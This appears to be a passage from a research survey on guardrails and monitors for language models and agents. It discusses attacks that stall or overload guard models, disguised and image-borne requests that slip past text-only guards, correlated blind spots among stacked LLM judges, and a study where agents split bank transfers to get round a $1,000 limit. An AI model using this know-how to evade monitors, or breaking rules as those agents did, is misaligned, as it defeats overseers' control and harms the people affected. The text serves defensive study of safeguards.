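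When a safety check stalls, the system can ask a person to decide, but people often approve dangerous actions. Willison (2026) reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6 percent refused it, while Anthropic says its automated check would have blocked 89 percent of such commands. These figures come from the company that sells the check, and people might be more careful if warned that the check had failed. Without such a warning, asking a tired user to approve a stalled action may be little safer than letting it through unchecked.

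As with malware scanners, failing open helps an attacker who wants something harmful to get through, and failing closed helps one who wants the work to stop. The second kind of attacker might be an intruder whose traces an agent is investigating, or a saboteur who wants a rival's software to miss a deadline. Honest users lose protection when a system fails open and time when it fails closed.

The right choice also depends on why the guard failed. During an accidental outage, nearly all the waiting actions are harmless, so a system that fails open will rarely do damage. But an attacker who stalls the guard can choose the moment and have a harmful action waiting. A developer who sets the policy for ordinary outages may therefore choose to fail open, which is the wrong choice during an attack, when the guard matters most.

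Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins whichever policy the developer chooses. This is too pessimistic, because the two outcomes aren't equally bad and the developer doesn't need the same policy for every action. A shopping agent could fail open when it searches for products and fail closed when it pays. An attacker who stalled the guard could then still prevent purchases but could not get an unchecked payment through.

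However, blocking an action can be unsafe. Anthropic tunes its check mainly against overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting parts of a shared project after a vague request to tidy up. Willison describes attacks on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which the check sometimes allowed a malicious process to start, then stopped the agent from ending it.

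### Guards that give short answers

Zhou and colleagues found no defence that solved the problem. They tried putting a small classifier that detects prompt injection in front of the guard. It gave familiar injection attempts a 100 percent probability of being an attack, but gave the researchers' texts less than 0.1 percent. Those texts were fluent and resembled ordinary safety guidance, so they had none of the features the classifier had learned to detect. This was only one filter, and a developer could train another on texts like these.

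Their most useful evidence for a defence comes from ShieldAgent, a guard that the planted text failed to delay. ShieldAgent checks agents that control a desktop computer. It makes three checks per action and has learned to give each answer in about 170 tokens. The planted text alone didn't make it write much more. The researchers got an 18-fold increase in tokens only by also forcing the model to continue past the point where it would normally stop. An attacker who can only plant text in a file can't do that, so the increase isn't evidence that such an attacker could stall the guard.

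A developer could therefore limit the delay by using a guard that gives only a score or a brief verdict. But Llama Guard also gives brief verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues made it block almost everything. Their attack required more knowledge of the guard than the attacks that stalled reasoning guards, so a short-answer guard may still be the better choice if the developer can keep its parameters secret. Running both attacks on the same guards would show how much protection a developer gives up by shortening the answers, but nobody has done this.

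A sudden delay can also be a warning. If checks normally take about a second and one takes 30, the last thing the agent read is a likely cause. The software could remove that page or file from the agent's memory and repeat the check without it, so the agent would lose one poisoned source instead of the whole task. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this defense. Attackers who can add text to a page the agent needs, for example in a customer review, could also use the defense to make the agent discard that page.

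## How much of the refusing a guardrail does itself

An attacker who disables a guard model removes only the protection the guard provided. Test results rarely show how much protection that was, because both the guard and the main model can refuse a harmful request. Researchers usually report total refusals and credit all of them to the guard.

Anthropic's 2025 tests were an exception because they showed how the share of successful attacks fell with each added layer. Without figures like those, a buyer can't tell an effective guard from a useless one placed in front of a model that already refuses attacks by itself.

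### Counting the two kinds of refusal

A tester who runs the whole system can separate the two kinds at no extra cost, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show. (They are a different team from the Zhang, Xiong and Mao of the previous section.) When a guard of the kind they tested blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the main model never receives the request, so no refusal can come from both. The tester counts exact copies of the fixed message and then uses a language model to find refusals among the remaining answers. If g is the number of guard blocks and m the number of refusals by the main model, the guard's share is

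g / (g + m)

In one test of 100 harmful requests, the guard blocked 28 and the main model refused 34 of the others. The guard therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45 percent.

That guard was WildGuard, a text-only model from the research institute Allen AI. Zhang and colleagues put it in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent 100 requests in each test and found that the guard's share of the refusals depended on the text it received.

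| What WildGuard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | 36 or 91, depending on the model | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

These settings differ in how the requests were worded as well as in what the guard reads, although Zhang and colleagues say that only the latter differs. The requests inside images were in plain words, while the others were disguised. When WildGuard received the plain requests as text, it blocked all 100. The fair comparisons are therefore 0 versus 100 percent for plain requests and about 45 versus 99 percent for disguised ones, which are still large differences for a single guard.

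The researchers thought of this analysis after collecting the data, which makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there. To guard against that, they wrote down two predictions and checked them on 20 further sets of results, and both held. Repeating the tests with disguised requests also gave nearly the same counts.

The claim that the guard did less than half of the refusing is less certain, because it depends on how partial answers are counted. In the test where the guard made 28 blocks, the model refused 34 times, but in 13 of those refusals it then partly complied and gave harmful material. Leaving out those 13 raises the guard's share to 57 percent. The guard's share also rises above half with Pixtral for that disguise, but for the other disguise it stays below half on either count.

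A count of the model's refusals can also be too low. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studied assistants that look up documents before answering and whose instructions include "I don't know" as a standard reply. Documents planted to stop the assistants from answering produced 212 of these replies. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked again, 206 of the replies became explicit refusals. A tester who read the original replies as a lack of knowledge would have missed those refusals and overstated how much of the refusing was done by any guard in front of the model. This error would matter little in the test with 28 blocks, where only three answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

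### Why a deployed guard can't reach 99 percent

In the 99 percent setting, the main model received the disguised request, but the testers gave WildGuard the original wording. That can't happen in real use, because an attacker sends only the disguised text. Attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time in this setting, compared with 25 to 48 percent when WildGuard read the disguised text.

Testers can make this mistake without noticing, because their data contains both versions of each request. Zhang and colleagues examined the software for several other tests, along with a widely used benchmark that stores the two versions side by side without marking which is which. They found no published score that the mistake had inflated. The only confirmed case is in their own measurements, so they have shown that the mistake is easy to make but not that it is common.

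The error can make an ineffective defence look good. ECSO, another defence, has the main model check its own answer and write a safer one if necessary. With the original requests, it appeared to reduce the attack success rate by 8 to 38 percentage points. With the disguised requests, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues expected the original wording of a request to help ECSO recognise harmful answers, but it made no measurable difference to recognition. In the two tests where the wording's effect was large enough to trace, the effect came from the step that writes the replacement answer. In that step, the model was answering a plain request instead of a disguised one, and a plain request is presumably easier to refuse.

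A defence that doesn't have to interpret the attacker's text avoids this problem. SemanticSmooth rewords each request several times and takes a majority vote among the answers. It cut one disguise's success rate against InternVL3 from 57 percent to 2 or 3 percent, whichever version of the request the testers gave the voting step. It was much less effective against the other disguise, so its protection also depends on the attack.

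### Guards that never receive the request

The 0 percent result comes from a limit on the kinds of input a guard can read. Zhang and colleagues compared WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which read only text, with GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images. They sent the same harmful requests as text and as writing inside an image. They then repeated the test with harmless requests, some ordinary and some chosen because they sound alarming. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

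| Guard | Request sent as | Harmful | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text-only guards never received the image. For all 300 requests, they read only the same sentence asking the model to answer the question in the image, so they gave the same verdict every time. Better training examples or a different threshold can improve a guard that misjudges requests it can read. Here, more training on harmful requests wouldn't help, and a threshold low enough to block one of these messages would block all of them. The developer has to give the guard the image's content, either by using a multimodal guard or by extracting the text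 from the image first.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the multimodal guard, GuardReasoner-VL. Without any guard, Pixtral gave harmful answers to 60 of the 100 image requests. That number was 59 and 61 with the text-only guards, and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL. However, GuardReasoner-VL also blocked about one in nine ordinary harmless image requests, while the text-only guards blocked none.

Wider coverage also gives attackers another way to make a guard block harmless content. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack by Shi and colleagues that makes imperceptible changes to ordinary pictures so that a multimodal guard flags them. The attacker needs access to the guard's parameters, and pictures altered to fool one guard fooled others only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time.

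Guards may miss other inputs besides images. Some of the guards compared in *UniGuard* (2026), such as Llama Guard 3, were trained on users' messages and models' answers, while one, AgentDoG, was trained on records of an agent's tool use. A developer who attaches a chat guard to an agent needs to check whether the guard receives the files and web pages the agent reads, because prompt injections arrive in them.

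### Refusals and harm prevented

The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. Measuring that requires running the same requests without the guard and comparing the results, which Zhang and colleagues also did. The next table shows WildGuard's results for 100 requests in each row and includes one of the two disguises.

| Main model and form of request | Guard blocks | Guard's share | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
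|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, plain text | 100 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Pixtral, plain text | 100 | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| InternVL3, disguised text | 28 | 45% | 57 | 48 |
| Pixtral, disguised text | 28 | 44% | 60 | 44 |
| InternVL3, image | 0 | 0% | 8 | 7 |
| Pixtral, image | 0 | 0% | 60 | 59 |

WildGuard blocked all 100 plain requests in front of both models, but this prevented 45 harmful answers from Pixtral and only 5 from InternVL3. InternVL3 would have refused 96 of those requests anyway, but the blocks were attributed to WildGuard because it checked the requests first.

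The guard blocked 28 disguised requests to InternVL3, but harmful answers fell by only 9, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the blocked requests would probably not have produced a harmful answer. A guard can therefore account for a large share of refusals but add little safety if it mostly blocks requests that the model would have refused.

Conversely, a high refusal total can hide a guard that blocks nothing. When the 100 requests arrived as images, InternVL3 refused all of them with the multimodal guard and 91 with a text-only guard. The multimodal guard made 99 of those refusals, but the text-only guard made none, so InternVL3 itself made all 91. A buyer who saw only the totals might consider the two guards nearly equal. If the buyer credited the text-only guard and switched to a less cautious model such as Pixtral, most of the protection would disappear.

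Either the guard or the underlying model can wrongly refuse a request, so the guard can be blamed for the model's refusals. When Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant image to 100 harmless requests, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79 without any added defence and 81 with ECSO. Someone who tested only the defended system might have concluded that ECSO was blocking four-fifths of harmless requests.

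Outsiders have more trouble telling guard blocks from model refusals because they don't know the guard's fixed message. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who did this quite reliably using response times, status codes and writing style. An attacker could use the same clues to choose which layer to attack. The developers who publish combined totals could get exact figures for each layer from data they already have.

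### Guards tested on new prompts

A guard's contribution also depends on how familiar the attacks are. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, with no main model behind them, on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Accuracy here means the share of prompts a guard classified correctly, by blocking harmful ones and allowing harmless ones.

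| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy and the largest drop from the public prompts to the new ones. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because the public prompts included about 500 harmless ones, while nearly all the new prompts were labelled harmful. But this doesn't explain the drop, since Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

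The labels on the new prompts are a bigger problem. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother died, and someone who asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. He apparently expected guards to block both. Many people would say a guard should allow them, in which case some recorded misses were correct decisions. The labellers agreed closely, but they could have shared an overly strict standard. With only 145 new prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

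Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but says he can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler, often presenting a request as business or academic work, so a guard trained on neither set might still have done worse on the new ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new prompts as blunt as the public ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. One detector had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0 on 200 prompts published after its release. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a score of 0 means it caught nothing. *GuardNet* interprets this as memorisation. Part of the drop may instead reflect a mismatch, if the detector was meant to find prompt injections and the new prompts were ordinary harmful requests.

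Those 200 prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young counted among his public collections. Even a good test becomes less informative as developers train on it, and a recent guard may have been trained on prompts that weren't used to train an older one.

A guard's accuracy on new prompts is a more useful measure than how little its accuracy drops on them, because a guard that guessed at random would show no drop. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they handle new prompts, and he praises IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small drop. Across the whole test, however, this guard caught only half of the harmful prompts and blocked or otherwise misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

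Two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of labelling it, which is worse than misclassifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1 percent. When asked for an example of disinformation, the Granite model wrote a fake news story. Not all the answers were harmful, since one was a role-played conversation about returning a purchase. Young found these answers with a program that flagged long, conversational responses, and he checked only a sample by hand.

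Young warns that such a guard could become a source of harmful content. That would happen only if the surrounding software showed the guard's text to the user, and most software needs only the label. The more likely danger is that the software finds no label and has to either let the content through or block it.

### Violations that a check prevented

For agents, the equivalent of counting refusals is counting the harmful actions that took effect. The count is the same for an agent that never tries anything forbidden and one that tries constantly but is always blocked.

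Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempts separately in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open-weight models tasks at a simulated bank, where the rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. Each model received the same requests with no tools, with a tool that let violations go through, and with a tool that blocked them.

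In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. With the blocking tool, it tried to send the full amount and failed. A check based only on the size of each transfer would have allowed the two smaller ones.

When the requests involved some arithmetic, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82 percent of runs, and violations took effect in 41 percent. The researchers counted completed violations in the setting where nothing blocked them, so these figures don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the environment's enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe actions.

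The exact halving may come from how they counted. They ran 50 requests of each type with each tool but report these rates for 100 runs, apparently combining the two tools. If the model attempted a violation in 82 of the 100 runs, and half of the runs used a tool that blocked violations, about 41 violations would take effect even if the model behaved the same with both tools. The 41 percent therefore doesn't measure how often a guard succeeds.

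The attempt rate is still informative. Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it attempted or completed violations in 63 percent of runs, even on the most straightforward requests. A test of its written answers would have missed this, as would a test that counted only completed violations while a perfect check was running.

Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks behind a check that catches everything. One attempts 82 violations and the other attempts none, but both complete none. If the check later starts to miss 5 percent of attempts, the first agent will complete about four violations per 100 tasks and the second will still complete none. If the check fails and lets everything through, the first will complete all 82.

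A model that attempts a violation may have made an arithmetic error or misunderstood the limit, without intending to break a rule, although Yu and colleagues sometimes describe attempts as intentional. The study covers only one simulated task, which the researchers designed to provoke failures, so its rates don't predict how often current agents would attempt violations in ordinary work.

Developers can record blocked attempts as well as completed actions, but a rise in blocks could mean that the agent is attempting more violations, that an attacker is planting text to trigger the check, or that the check has started blocking legitimate work. Someone has to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out which.

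## Whether stacked checks on agent actions fail independently

Developers often check an agent's actions with a rule layer and one or more LLM judges, on the assumption that the miss rates multiply.

Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 written examples of agent actions. Of these, 560 are labelled as dangerous actions that a check should block, 379 as harmless, and 180 as deserving only a warning. The rule layer compares an action's text with 174 patterns. The four judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check had to answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person.

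### Two pairs of checks

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5 percent). If their misses were independent, about six actions (1.1 percent) would have gotten past both judges. Instead, 29 actions (5.2 percent) did.

The rule layer missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, slightly more than either judge. But combining it with Opus worked much better than combining the two judges. If the rule layer's misses were independent of Opus's, about 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions would get past both. The actual figure was 1.3 percent, or 7 actions.

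The difference comes from how much the checks' misses overlap. Haiku missed 49 percent of the actions that Opus missed, nearly five times its overall miss rate. The rules missed 12 percent of them, slightly less than their overall miss rate. A developer who already used Opus would therefore have gained more by adding the rules than by adding Haiku, even though the rules missed more actions overall.

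### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Let J be the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and let g be the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number is then

n = ln J / ln g

It tells us how many independent layers, each with a miss rate of g, would let through the same share of dangerous actions. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so

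ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, so

ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1

The two judges gave about as much protection as one and a third independent layers (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 1.5), while the rules and Opus gave about as much as two (1.7 to 2.5). The second interval is wider because only 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus. That is one fewer than multiplying their miss rates predicts, which puts the estimate slightly above two, but the difference could easily be chance.

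The measure can also look good when a layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 5 percent of dangerous actions, another misses 50 percent, and the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. Together they still miss 5 percent, but the formula gives 1.6 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each result, which is the value the stack would have if its misses overlapped completely:

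floor = ln(miss rate of the best layer) / ln g

The floor is 1 when all the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates differ more. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so unequal miss rates don't explain the difference between the two pairs.

The next table counts "review" as a miss, which is stricter than the counting used above.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Dangerous actions that every layer missed |
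|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.22 | 1.15 | 53 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.32 | 1.05 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.44 | 1.17 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.86 | 1.01 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 2.09 | 1.06 | 7 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

On this count, the rules and any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

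### Adding judges from other companies

Yang found little benefit from mixing models from different companies in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Pairs of Claude models scored 1.22 to 1.32 equivalent layers, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because GPT-5.5's answers came from an older run with no record of its settings. Yang later tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairings with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, and the lowest score was with GPT-5.5.

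Other researchers have found similar overlap outside agent security. Yang cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models from different companies both get something wrong, they give the same wrong answer in most cases. Yang also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing each other.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tried combining judges that look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) used 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks generated by another model. They took a weighted average of the judges' scores and flagged prompts above a threshold, rather than letting any one judge block a prompt. They measured success by F1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

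| Judges combined | Combinations tested | Combinations that beat every smaller group of the same judges | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | not applicable | 0.880 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best group of three was only slightly better than GPT-5.1 alone. Because it was the best of 25 combinations, its score probably overstates the gain.

Le and colleagues think additional judges can add conflicting signals. But a weighted average can give a poor judge almost no weight, so adding one needn't make the result much worse. The researchers chose the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With so few attacks, they may have fitted the weights to chance patterns in the first part. Their results don't measure independence directly, but they give a developer little reason to add a fourth judge.

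### A better score without better protection

A layer can also become more accurate without making the stack safer. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered the layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting "review" as a miss. But the pack caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all of its new catches were in one collection of actions, and all four judges had already caught each of those.

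Yang measured what a new layer adds by forming every possible group of three judges and counting the dangerous actions that all three missed and the layer caught.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | New catches in each of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22 and 28 |
| Rule layer with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 17, 19, 22 and 28 |
| The remaining judge | varies | 0, 3, 6 and 13 |
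| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2, 2, 2 and 3 |

Yang totals the new catches across groups and reports 86 for the rules and 22 for a fourth judge. Those totals can count one action several times because the groups overlap, so the count for each group is easier to interpret. The rules still made more new catches than the fourth judge in every group. The simple list missed six-sevenths of the dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had missed, while the cloud pack caught none of those. The pack would still be useful to a developer who runs the rules without a judge.

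### Whether "review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other checks did. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate check, but if "review" counts as a miss, it missed 9.8 percent and its accuracy was unremarkable.

Yang says the choice of counting rule reversed five conclusions, each time favouring GPT-5.5 when "review" counted as a catch, but "reversed" is too strong for some of them. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but it blocked only 13 and referred the other 8 to a person. When only blocks count, its advantage as a partner from another company shrinks by about half but doesn't disappear.

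Other comparisons reverse depending on how "review" is counted. If it counts as a catch, all four judges together missed 5 dangerous actions, while the rules and Haiku missed 9. If it counts as a miss, the four judges missed 19 and the rules and Haiku missed 14.

Whether a referral to a human reviewer should count as a catch depends on what the reviewer does, and Yang had no reviewers to test. Counting every referral as a catch is generous, because few testers in the Anthropic study described earlier refused a clearly dangerous command. A system with no reviewer would have to block the action or let it through.

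### Hard actions and shared blind spots

Two judges may both miss an action that is hard for any check to assess. Deleting a folder, for instance, may be routine or disastrous depending on its contents, which aren't visible in the command. The judges may also share a blind spot, such as a way of disguising commands that neither learned to recognise. A judge with different training might remove a shared blind spot, but an action that is hard to assess may need more context or a person's decision.

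These causes can produce the same miss rates in a pair of judges. Suppose a fifth of dangerous actions are hard, each judge misses half of the hard ones at random, and neither misses an easy one. Each judge then misses 10 percent of the dangerous actions and both miss 5 percent, almost exactly as Haiku and Opus did, even though they share no blind spot. Suppose instead that both judges always miss one type of action that makes up 4.7 percent of the total, and that each randomly misses 5.6 percent of the rest. Again, each misses 10 percent and both miss 5 percent.

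Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Yang traces the theory to Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who showed that if some inputs are harder than others, that is enough to make separately written versions fail together. The following year, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment and found that it did not hold.

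The mathematics is short. Let θ be the chance that a version, or a judge, fails on a particular input. If two versions have the same θ for each input and otherwise fail independently, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, even if their developers had no contact.

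Littlewood and Miller (1989) modelled the failures of versions developed in different ways. Two methods, A and B, may find different inputs hard, so each needs its own θ. The chance that both fail then becomes

(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then does better than multiplying their failure rates would predict. A rule layer matches patterns in the text while a judge interprets it, so they are more likely to have a low covariance than two judges are.

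Yang tried to separate difficulty from shared blind spots by scoring each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how "review" was counted. That range is too wide to settle the question. A more basic problem is that a blind spot shared by all the judges would also make an action look difficult by this score.

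Yang also checked whether disguised commands were a shared blind spot. Pairs of judges both missed these commands less often than other dangerous actions, the opposite of what a shared blind spot would cause. But each pair shared at most three misses among the 65 actions with the clearest disguises, and the judges may share blind spots unrelated to disguise.

### Rules on unfamiliar actions

The 1,119 actions came from three collections by the AgentTrust project, whose system supplied the rule layer. The project tuned its rules on one collection and added rules when actions in another exposed gaps. The third covers cloud services, databases and similar subjects that the standard rules don't target. The rules missed about 6 percent of the dangerous actions in each of the first two collections and 52.9 percent in the third.

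The third collection was easy for the judges. With "review" counted as a catch, Yang's figures imply that Opus and GPT-5.5 each missed 1 of its 87 dangerous actions, Sonnet missed 3 and Haiku missed 4. The rules caught two of Haiku's misses and none of the other judges' misses. Across all three collections, the rules caught 52 of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, but all 52 were in the collections that the project had used to tune or extend the rules. The later additions to the rules don't explain this success, because they changed the verdict on only one dangerous action in the collection that prompted them, where the existing rules already covered most of the threats.

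Combining the collections also makes the rules look more independent of the judges than they may be, because the rules did worst where the judges did best. When Yang compared actions only with others in the same collection, a judge's odds of missing an action were 1.7 to 4 times higher if the rules had missed it too. Chance could explain these differences, but too few actions got past both checks to rule out a real overlap. Yang separately tested whether the data could establish independence and concluded that they could not.

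On actions from another team, adding rules to a judge still worked better than adding a second judge, but the advantage was smaller. Yang ran the rules and three Claude models on 558 risky pieces of code from a public test set, and every check missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections, so their combined miss rate was no longer close to the product of their separate miss rates. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

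Nobody in the study was trying to beat the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and may also be able to include text that misleads the judge. A score near 2 equivalent layers therefore does not measure how the pair would perform against someone looking for actions that both miss.

Yang also has a stake in the result because Yang developed AgentTrust. The paper is a preprint with a single author. However, Yang published each layer's verdicts, listed seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis, and warned readers not to assume that adding a rule layer is enough.

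### False alarms in the same stacks

Yang doesn't report the total false alarms for any combined stack, which developers need to know, but the figures for single judges give a range. Of the 379 harmless actions, Haiku wrongly flagged 18 and Opus 16. Together they would flag between 18 and 34, or 4.7 to 9 percent, depending on how many false alarms they share.

On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on the same actions. A stack of the two would therefore flag 28 of the actions, or 11.4 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for either check alone.

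Each of the four main judges flagged at most one of the 17 harmless actions that the rules flagged. Adding the rules to any of these judges would therefore create at least 16 more false alarms, or 6.5 percent of the 246 harmless actions. Low overlap makes the rules useful for catching dangerous actions that a judge misses, but it also means that almost all their false alarms add to the total.

False alarms also varied between runs. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6 of the 379 harmless actions in an early run and 76 in a later one, after Yang had changed the instructions and the way the judge received the actions. Yang requested Opus 5 throughout the main run, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name in the log. A developer's figures for a stack may therefore stop applying even if the developer changes nothing.

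### Seven layers against an adaptive attack

The closest earlier study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), used attacks that adapted to the layers, but it tested jailbreaks instead of agent actions. It protected Vicuna, a small open-weight model, with seven layers and attacked each one separately, using 100 harmful requests. The layers included the guard model Llama Guard 3, filters for unusual text, and probes that read the model's internal activity.

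The first version of the paper reported that every measurable pair of layers tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. A correlation of 0 means that one layer's failures don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same requests. Yang's pairs of judges had correlations of 0.33 to 0.60 when "review" counted as a miss, which Yang presents as agreeing with the earlier study.

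In a revised version of the study, Alotaibi and colleagues ran the attack several times with no safety layer, and the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. With improved methods, the pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, no higher than chance variation around 0.62 would allow. This changes what the earlier correlations mean, because the attack tended to succeed on the same requests whether or not a layer was present. The researchers also found a flaw in their original experiment, which had reused the same random choices for different layers, so the attack could repeat itself exactly against any two layers that had no effect on it.

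The attack succeeded 74 percent of the time without protection and 3 percent of the time against Llama Guard, but five of the other six layers made no clear difference. Two layers that block nothing will always fail on the same requests, so their correlation doesn't show whether they would share weaknesses if they worked. Llama Guard did worse against a different attack, in which a language model rewrote the harmful requests. That attack got past the guard 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

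The researchers also attacked the layers together. They left out Llama Guard because it stopped nearly everything in the main attack and would have hidden any effect of the others. Based on the separate tests, they expected 47 percent of attacks to get past all six remaining layers, but 57 percent did. The error was in the opposite direction in the original version, where the prediction was 19 percent and no attacks succeeded. Neither experiment supports estimating a stack's protection from separate tests of its layers.

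The whole stack also blocked more harmless requests than its layers did when tested separately. Llama Guard alone left 26 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, including some that Vicuna would have refused anyway. Across separate tests of all seven layers, 60 prompts went unanswered at least once. The full stack left 83 unanswered, including 23 that were answered in every separate test. These prompts resemble harmful ones, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use.

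The extra refusals came from interactions between layers, the problem Perrow described in nuclear plants. One layer adds instructions encouraging the model to refuse, and another rewords the request several times and takes the majority answer. Together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. The formula for adding up wrong blocks doesn't account for this because it assumes that each layer judges a request without changing what the others receive. The full stack let through 2.3 percent of attacks, compared with 3 percent for Llama Guard alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

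## A ten-layer guardrail stack in a simulated nuclear control room

Alotaibi and colleagues tested their seven layers on only one model, so their results can't show whether the layers would protect other models equally well. NRT-Bench, which researchers released in June 2026, tests one stack of layers around several models in a simulated nuclear control room. The researchers report that the stack made attacks less successful against one model and more successful against another. The second result, if real, directly measures safety layers making a system less safe, but the published numbers support it only weakly.

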